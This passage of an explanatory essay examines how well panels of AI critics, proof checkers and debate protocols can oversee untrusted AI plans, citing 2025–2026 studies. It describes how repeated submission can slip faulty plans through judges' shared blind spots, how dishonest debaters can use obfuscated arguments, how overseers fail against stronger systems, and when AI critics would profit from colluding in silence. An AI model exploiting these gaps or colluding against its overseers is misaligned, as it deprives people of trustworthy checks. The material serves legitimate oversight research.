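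Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers. The main task was to read two statements and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. On a separate test, in which the models chose the better of two answers to a request, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99.

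On the main task, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

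Some of the correlation may come from items with no clear answer, because Kohli deliberately included many on which the human annotators disagreed. But even on the easiest items, where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Several of the nine models were also old by 2026, and newer ones might differ more from each other, though other researchers' findings about the most accurate models give little reason to expect this.

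Manrique and colleagues also held a majority vote among their 15 models on the legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote still did much better than the models' average accuracy of about 75%, so the paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too strong. Voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best and has no answer key to find out. But 15 independent voters of average quality would have reached about 98%, so most of the potential benefit was lost.

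At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses. This figure is more relevant than the result of the vote when one good objection is enough to stop a plan. The vote lost the knowledge because it rejects a minority's answer even when the minority is well informed. To use that knowledge, someone must be able to recognise the right answer when only one or two models give it.

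### Why separate systems make the same mistakes

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program, which people at two universities had written separately. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

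Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", in words quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, but they limited this conclusion to the particular problem in their experiment. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

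People who never speak to one another can still fail on the same tasks, because some tasks are harder for everyone. Suppose two such checkers each miss 10% of faults on average. If all faults were equally hard, both would miss the same 1% of them. But suppose a tenth of the faults are subtle, and each checker misses 55% of the subtle ones and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% on average, but both miss the same 3.25%. In general, if each checker misses a given fault with probability θ, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is the mean of θ², which exceeds the square of the mean of θ by the variance of θ.

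Question difficulty explains only part of why language models make the same errors. Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but did worse on harder items, measuring difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main task, or 14% when measured on a finer scale, and never more than about a third on the other datasets. Most of the shared errors therefore seem to come from something the models have in common rather than from questions that people also find hard.

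*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. But the differences between pairs of models are informative. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

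The best judges tend to be the most alike, which makes a good panel harder to assemble. In Kohli's study, too, keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93.

Shared errors also distort how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and its answers as the answer key for the others, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and the overrating was often especially large for models from its own company. Each judge underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

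Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own output *self-preference*. The judges in this test showed something very similar even though they weren't told whose answers they were marking, so removing the authors' names from plans, as the ministry does, won't eliminate it. But the judges never read the other models' reasons. A critic that reads a good argument may revise its judgement, so the bias in a real review could be smaller.

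### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Systems may also come to share a trait because one was trained on another's output. One example is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student in some cases names the cat far more often than it did before this training.

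The effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The paper also cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one family of models and 1.3 in another. They take this as a sign that the trait travels through details of the network's weights rather than the meaning of the data. If so, an auditor who reads the training data will find nothing wrong with it. Hadley and Gultepe report that examining how the data would change the student's weights is a promising alternative.

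Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most of the experiments on openly available models used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original network unchanged. The effect weakened or vanished when the add-on was too small or too large, and it also vanished when they trained the whole network. It depended on context too. When one student model received the same standing instructions as during training, it named the wolf in 50% of its replies, compared with 9% before training. With no standing instructions, it did so in 13%. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose that service's training method.

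If a company trains its checker on text from the model it is supposed to check, and both come from one base model, the two may end up sharing traits that nobody can find by reading the text. The effect is fragile and may seldom matter in practice, and a fondness for wolves is very different from a habit of overlooking faults. Still, training the checker on material from elsewhere is an inexpensive way to avoid the risk.

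### Selecting for the blind spot

The 5% figure for a shared blind spot assumes that faults arise at random. But people who use AI systems to generate plans usually ask for many and keep the one that scores best, which selects for whatever the judges overrate, even if no system intends it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far a panel of judges protects against this. ("Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring.) In a simple version of their model, each judge's score for a plan is the plan's true quality, plus an error *c* that all the judges share, plus an error *u* of the judge's own. If *J* judges average their scores, then

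variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

expected disagreement = (*J* − 1)/*J* × Var(*u*)

Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. The shared error also doesn't affect how much the judges disagree, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates a plan by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be for a plan that was better by that amount and rated without the shared error. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

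They also show that searching makes this worse. Suppose somebody generates *K* candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. Under their assumptions about how errors vary, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* measures the spread of the panel's average error. Any error that applies equally to all the candidates adds to this, but doesn't affect which one wins. For 6 candidates the limit is about 1.9 times the square root of *v*, and for 1,000 it is 3.7 times. The limit grows slowly as the search widens, and it is lower for a panel whose members share no errors, because *v* is smaller.

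In one experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and judges chose among them. A panel of five judges overstated the quality of the answers less than single judges did, and chose a correct answer for 2.8 percentage points more of the problems. But the panel chose correctly for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did not reliably choose better answers than a plain average. In another test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. These were small models, and the one writing the answers was right in only about 3% of its attempts, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to the best systems.

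Repeated submission can also get a faulty plan through a shared blind spot. If five checkers share a 5% blind spot and together pass 5.03% of faulty plans, a proposer that keeps sending new faulty plans has a better than even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts. More than 99% of the faulty plans that pass will be in the blind spot. The officials should therefore ask how many versions the critics rejected before approving this one.

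### Which differences help, and what they cost

Kohli and Chen both measured how much varying the judges changes the correlation. They used different tests, so the rows of this table are not directly comparable.

| Change to the panel | Correlation of errors before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions or make answers more random (Kohli) | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| Have the judges reason in writing first (Kohli) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
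| Pair models from different developers, not the same one (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The same, on a mixture of subjects (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Use different models of similar quality, not repeated answers from one (Chen) | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The biggest gain comes from replacing copies with different models. By the formula for effective votes, lowering the correlation between nine judges from 0.80 to 0.42 raises their effective votes from 1.2 to 2.1. Using models from several developers adds less than one might hope, as the two models in Kohli's panel whose errors were most alike came from Anthropic and Google. Assigning models different roles, such as sceptic and accountant, may have other uses, but rewording the instructions did almost nothing to make Kohli's judges independent.

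Using different models improves a majority vote only if the models are about equally good. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the trios' majority votes were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than their best members, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar quality, three different ones beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

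In the results so far, systems with different designs still share many of their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. When a decision model called Jev was wrong and very confident, the language models judging the same item gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. That overlap is less surprising, because the Decider is a retrained version of a general language model.

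Human ratings served as the right answers in these tests, so raters' unstated habits may explain some of the apparent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Having a decision model pass its uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, and they conclude that this approach mainly saves money.

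Human judges probably make more varied errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on tasks where the nine models are worth 2.2 to 2.5. The human estimate may be too high, because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and takes their own majority as the truth. People are also slow and expensive, and no panel of them could screen every action of 30,000 agents.

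Among AI systems, differences that go back to the original training seem to matter most. Afrin and Shihab cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that panels of judges work better when the members differ before their final training than when they differ only in that final stage. Drexler's compact learners, each taught from separate audited material, would differ from the start. They are still only a proposal, so nobody knows whether their errors would be less alike.

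Producing *N* independent versions of a program costs around *N* times as much as producing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with large numbers of them. But if one model writes all the versions, they share an author, which the 27 programs of 1986 did not.

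Using a second instance of the same model as a checker costs only what it takes to run, but it adds little independence. A model from another developer costs about the same to rent and adds somewhat more independence. A model with substantially different origins would need its own training data and an expensive training run, and developers have little commercial reason to pay for a model that is less accurate but makes unusual errors.

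For the vaccine plant, about three critics of similar quality from different developers would probably provide most of the protection that adding more AI reviewers can give. After that, the ministry would do better to spend its money on a different kind of check, such as measuring the airflow in a test room. A faulty sensor can spoil the measurement, but there is no particular reason to expect this to happen on the same designs that language models misjudge.

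## Checking work that the checker could not have done

Checking work is often easier than producing it. An inspector can measure the airflow in a test room without knowing how to design a ventilation system. To find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, a person has to try one candidate after another, but anyone can confirm the answer, 89 × 97, with a single multiplication.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that finding the evidence is sometimes far harder than checking it, though nobody has proved this. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how slow such searches must be. If the disproof holds, some searches are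 faster than experts thought, but finding evidence could still sometimes be far harder than checking it.

Showing that something has a fault is usually much easier than showing that it has none. Suppose the software for a valve in the vaccine plant takes a 64-bit number as its input. One input that makes the valve stick proves the software has a fault, and an engineer can try it in a second. To show by testing that no such input exists, the engineer would have to try all 2⁶⁴ inputs, which takes about 585 years at a billion a second. The ministry can likewise check the faults its critics report more easily than it can check that they have reported every fault.

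The firmness of a check depends on the kind of work. The table starts with the firmest.

| Kind of work | Example from the vaccine plant | What settles it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The airlock software never unlocks both doors at once | A proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement describes the real doors |
| Test or measurement | Air flows out of the clean room, never in | An instrument | Conditions that nobody tested |
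| Prediction that comes due | The steel tanks will arrive by March | The delivery | Decisions that can't wait until March |
| Plan that nobody can try first | The whole plant, over 20 years | Human judgement | Whether the judges noticed what was important |

For predictions, people can choose a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Suppose a system says that the tanks will arrive on time with probability *p*, while it really believes the probability is *q*. If its penalty is the square of its error, it expects to pay

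*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so a system that tries only to minimise the penalty does best by reporting its actual estimate. But the rule works only if somebody eventually sees the outcome and the system tries to score well. A good record on deliveries doesn't guarantee an honest answer to a question that nobody can score for 20 years.

People can move parts of a large plan up the table. The ministry can't build the plant twice, but it can ask for a proof about the airlock and a measurement in a test room. Somebody still has to judge the rest of the plan.

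### How a small program checks a large proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, where every term has an exact definition. An AI system then looks for a proof by any method. Lean expands the proposed proof into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed list of rules. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

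Lean's kernel is only a few thousand lines of code, and it uses no information about who wrote the proof or why. An author can try to cheat by marking a gap with a special keyword or adding a convenient assumption as an axiom, but Lean can list both, so the recipient can reject a proof that contains them. The kernel might have a bug, so careful recipients also run a second kernel that other programmers wrote independently.

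A system can get a faulty plan past a panel of judges by submitting repeatedly. This doesn't work against a proof checker, which rejects every invalid proof, however many the system submits, unless one exploits a bug in the checker's kernel.

Automated proof checking makes it possible to accept work from strangers. One project on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, collected 2,349 verified proofs in under two weeks from eight human contributors and an uncounted number of AI agents. Nobody had to find out whether the agents were honest. The figures are the project's own, and many of the proofs may be trivial.

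In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on old open problems, each with a Lean proof (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the written papers ran to 249 pages, but someone who only wanted to know whether the theorems were true could read twelve formal statements instead.

### The 722 manuscripts

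On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

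The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. One would expect this if Lean checking works, but a single sign error is weak evidence that it does.

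About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of 700 AI mathematics papers have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the collection to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the majority that no machine has checked. Mathematicians have to read those papers themselves, and Infobae reports that one mathematician described some of the writing as AI slop. OpenAI had already remarked in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

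thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. This is reasonable evidence, but it was weak in the first days after the release, when hardly anyone could have read a long proof closely. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. For a theorem with a Lean proof, the failures don't affect whether it is true. For the other papers they matter more, since a reader who knows how often the model fails, and whether it notices, can better judge how much to trust an unchecked argument.

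### What the formal statement leaves out

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what people had in mind. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). An engineer who doesn't know this might define a tank's safety margin as the pressure it can bear minus the pressure it will face, and enter both as natural numbers. The margin could then never be negative, so an AI system could prove that "the margin is at least zero" for any tank, including one that will burst.

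An untrusted system that writes both the statement and the proof can choose a statement that is easy to prove. People therefore need to write the statement themselves or read it carefully. Either is usually much less work than reading the proof, but takes someone who knows both the subject and the formal language.

A written paper can also differ from the formal proof published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this simply with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public flagship model. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When a user asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof.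 Lean's kernel had therefore checked a different argument from the written one, which was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a far more important case. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point, OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

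The same researchers prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one paper with one formal proof, as the researchers did themselves. If the two differ, a reader who only needs the final theorem can still rely on the Lean version, but one who builds on an intermediate result from the paper may be relying on a claim that no program has checked.

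Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The machine check therefore took about a fifth as long as the discovery. But almost two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

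### Two systems argue and a weaker judge decides

Most plans never become formal proofs. For questions that people must judge, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). It works like this:

1. The officials ask whether the plant's ventilation is safe. One AI system argues that it is, and another that it isn't.
2. The systems take turns to make short statements, and each can read what the other has written.
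3. When one makes a claim that the other thinks is false, the other challenges it, and the first has to support it with narrower claims.
4. They continue until they disagree about something the judge can settle, such as the fan capacity printed on a data sheet.
5. The judge picks a winner. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, so each system gains by exposing the other.

The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because it never has to follow the whole argument. Suppose two systems run the same calculation of a million steps and get different results. The judge asks each for its intermediate result at the halfway point. If these agree, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The judge repeats this on the disputed half, and after 20 halvings a single step is left, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge does that step by hand and learns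 which system was wrong.

The 2018 paper also shows that, in theory, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle every problem in *PSPACE* with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With one adviser, the same judge can settle the problems in NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class. Board games illustrate why a second debater helps. To prove that a position on a large board is winning, a player needs an answer to every possible reply, and there may be far too many to list. In a debate, the opponent chooses the reply it thinks is strongest, and the judge only has to follow that one line of play.

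This result holds only if the debaters play perfectly and truly compete, and the judge answers the small final question correctly. "AI Safety via Debate" expresses the hope that, in practice, lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's small experiment, a judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

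### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020, after running debates between people, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. The argument must have a flaw, but no single step looks wrong, and neither debater knows where the flaw is.

Suppose the argument for a dangerous ventilation design has 100 steps, and one of them is wrong. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it worked out the answer another way, but it can tell the judge only that some step must be wrong. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. A judge who accepts arguments unless someone finds a flaw will accept this one. The judge could instead reject every long argument, but would then also reject the correct ones, including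 those that the officials most need.

The halving method works for a calculation because each debater can say what the correct intermediate result is. It doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, where the honest debater may have no efficient way to find that out. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know either, so making such an argument takes little effort. This means we can't count on lying being harder than arguing honestly.

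Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover must then choose one of these claims and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

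In the ventilation example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't pick a step where it would reliably beat that estimate. The estimator still hasn't conceded the conclusion, because if the chances were independent, 100 steps at 99% each would all be true only 37% of the time. The estimator can therefore resist the argument with about as much computation as the prover used to make it.

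The guarantee requires honest arguments to be *stable*, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. The 100-step chain is unstable. If each step has a probability of 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance that all are true rises from 37% to 90%, and few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%. An honest prover would need a stable argument, perhaps one with several separate lines of evidence, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single step.

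Nobody has shown that every important truth has a stable argument. Engineers often seek something similar, since a design that is safe only if 100 assumptions all hold is a poor design. It might be sensible for the ministry to reject such a plan even if it is sound. But long chains of essential steps are normal in mathematics, and a proof checker is the better tool for those. The 2025 result is also a theorem about idealised players, so it can't establish how real models will behave.

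### How success falls as the gap grows

The earlier experiments on debate were encouraging when the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a story that the judges couldn't see. Compared with judging without help, debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results on tasks where the judge had all the information but was a weaker model. This second situation is closer to the one people worry about with superhuman systems.

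Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the gap in ability affects the result. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the stronger player's rating in the game is *D* points higher, the overseer wins with probability

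1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and a 9% chance if it is rated 400 points lower. But a rating in a particular game may not rise as fast as general ability, so the researchers fitted curves relating game rating to general ability in four games and used them to estimate the overseer's chances.

They also considered chains, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps are individually safer, but every step has to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that checking is easy enough to give each overseer a bonus of 400 points, and that the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four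 succeed 52% of the time. In this example the chain helps slightly, and most of the chance of success comes from the bonus.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for chained oversight:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their role | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate weakness in program code | 10.0% |
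| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the gap is wider. Debate does best, but a success rate of about half is far too low for a vaccine plant. The result for code is more worrying, because companies already use AI systems to review code that other AI systems wrote. These results come from simple games with models from 2025 or earlier, and the exact numbers will not carry over to other tasks.

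Mathematics in 2026 has produced anecdotes about weaker checkers, but no comparable measurement. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an older public model, called one of OpenAI's high-profile results "a serious hallucination". If the result is right, the weaker system dismissed something true because it was too surprising. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Navier–Stokes paper. Bastounis and colleagues told it which lemma concerned them, and it found the difference between four derivatives and five in under three and a half minutes. Astra had a narrow question and two exact texts to compare, which probably helped a great deal. An official may likewise get more from a weak critic by raising specific doubts than by asking whether the whole plan is good.

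### The AI doctor and the written guidelines

A medical simulation can look like evidence that one more AI system can rescue a corrupted group. *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) describes an AI doctor that answered 50 questions about common medicines. Four AI assistants advised it, all instructed to recommend the same wrong treatment. In one case, the right answer for high blood pressure was lisinopril, but the assistants claimed that "updated protocols" favoured hydroxyzine. The doctor noted that the guidelines mentioned lisinopril, but prescribed hydroxyzine because the assistants agreed.

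The researchers tried three kinds of doctor, then added a verifier that could overrule the final prescription after comparing it with the guideline answer.

| Doctor | Wrong prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Programmed to accept what more than three assistants agree on | 100% |
| Instructed to respect the majority | 98% |
| Instructed to reason independently | 98% |
| Instructed to respect the majority, with the verifier added | 0% |

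The design guaranteed the result in the first row, since there were always four assistants and they always agreed. The third row is hard to interpret. A prescription counted as wrong if it differed from the expected answer in any way, including the dose, and the independent doctor often named the right medicine with a different dose. The study has no run without the hostile assistants, so some of those errors might have occurred anyway. In a smaller trial with single questions, the independent doctor failed even with only two assistants, while the doctor that respected the majority resisted them. This also suggests that something other than group pressure contributed to the errors.

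The last row has a simpler explanation. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier relied on the "gold answers", which they also used to decide whether a prescription was right. A verifier that can read the answer key and overrule the doctor should score 100%. A short conventional program that looked up the stored answer to each question would have done just as well, so the experiment gives no reason to credit any of the improvement to a second AI system's judgement.

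All the measurable effect came from the guidelines, or at least from the stored answers, whose origin is unclear. According to the paper's description of its methods, the answers came from trusted clinical guidelines, but according to its ethics statement, ChatGPT generated question-and-answer pairs to reflect such guidelines. If ChatGPT wrote the answers, any error in its medical knowledge that entered them would have been treated as correct.

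The design is still good, because the assistants could not change the stored answer by repeating their claim. To find out what the AI verifier adds, researchers would need to give it real guidelines with no answer key, and compare it with a plain search program and with a doctor who can read the same guidelines. They would also need honest assistants in some runs, to see how often the verifier overrules good advice. In a hospital, the verifier would have to find the right page for a patient with three illnesses and work out whether the protocols had really been updated. Another AI system could help with that, but it could also make mistakes, and colluding assistants could mislead it.

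## Why untrusted systems might or might not collude

Suppose a critic notices that the vaccine plant's ventilation would spread contamination, but says nothing because it expects to gain if the plan goes ahead. This is *collusion*, meaning cooperation between AI systems against the purposes of the people who deployed them, whether or not the systems communicate. It differs from a shared blind spot because the critic knows about the fault. Adding critics then helps only if at least one is willing to report the fault. *Informing* means breaking a collusion by telling the humans or by giving the honest answer that exposes it.

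### Drexler's twelve conditions

Drexler argues that collusion depends on circumstances, and that the people who set up AI systems control most of those circumstances. On AI Prospects, he lists six conditions that help collusion, each with an opposite that hinders it.

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one informer | The plan can still succeed | The plan fails |
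| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others mostly can't observe |
| Common knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances | The systems lack shared knowledge of what matters to their strategy |

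Adding systems makes collusion harder mainly when a single informer can expose it. If 20 systems must keep a secret, any one of them can reveal it. But a commenter on Drexler's 2022 forum post pointed out that autocrats keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. Both are right, but about different cases. A coup needs only some of the circle to join, so a larger circle helps the plotters, whereas a faulty plan for the vaccine plant stays hidden only if every critic that could expose it keeps silent.

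Similar systems are likely to have similar goals and to respond in the same way to an opportunity to collude. Each can also predict the others by considering what it would do itself. A proposer and a critic with different training and opposed tasks have less basis for colluding.

Communication lets colluders agree on who will do what. Drexler added this pair after his 2019 report, which has only the other five. He also notes that systems don't need access to a shared clock and would find it harder to act at the same moment without one. The channel can be public. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises to one another through public announcements, until the European Commission made them stop.

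The same paper uses auctions to show why collusion is harder when the colluders can't observe one another. In an open auction with rising bids, cartel members can see at once when one of them breaks the agreement, and can punish that member by bidding higher. In a sealed-bid auction for a contract, a member can undercut the others and win before they find out. Memoryless critics that never see one another's reports are in a similar position to sealed bidders.

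Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A critic might be willing to keep quiet about the ventilation fault without knowing how many other critics are reading the plan or whether they have noticed the fault too. It may also not know whether the plan is real or a test in which the officials planted the fault.

Drexler concludes that people can prevent deceptive collusion among diverse question-answering systems, including superintelligent ones. His argument depends on designers being able to impose the conditions in the right-hand column, including the limits on what each system knows. He adds that these conditions are good engineering anyway, because several proposers give people a better choice, diverse critics find more errors, and fixed models give stable results.

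Some of the conditions are easier to meet than others. The ministry can hire many critics and clear their memories after each job. Making the critics different is harder when most available systems come from a few base models trained on much of the same text. Commenters on the 2022 post also doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models that work over the internet, or keep much strategic knowledge from a model trained on most of what people have written.

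Economists who study cartels have drawn up a list similar to Drexler's. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easier among a small group that interacts repeatedly, can observe and punish its members, and faces weak outside monitoring. The economists also include high stakes, which Drexler does not.

### A simple model of silence

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Twenty systems must all stay silent for a harmful plan to succeed. If each independently informs with probability 10%, the chance that all stay silent is

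0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If the 20 systems are copies that always decide alike, the chance that none informs is 90%. Each copy is still 10% likely to inform, but either all of them do or none do. With four base models and five instances of each, the chance is 0.9⁴, or 66%, if instances of the same model always decide alike and different models decide independently.

The model can also show when silence pays. Suppose a system that informs gets a reward of 1. If nobody informs, each system gets *V* from the plan, and if anyone does, the silent ones get nothing. A system that expects each of the other *N* − 1 to stay silent with probability *p*, independently, does better to stay silent if

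*V* × *p*ᴺ⁻¹ > 1

With 20 systems and a plan worth 100 times the reward for informing, silence pays when *p* is above about 78.5%. The threshold depends heavily on the number of systems:

| Systems that must stay silent | Silence pays if each other system stays silent with probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 20 | 78.5% |
| 100 | 95.5% |

The stakes matter too. If the plan is worth a million times the reward, the threshold for 20 systems falls to 48%.

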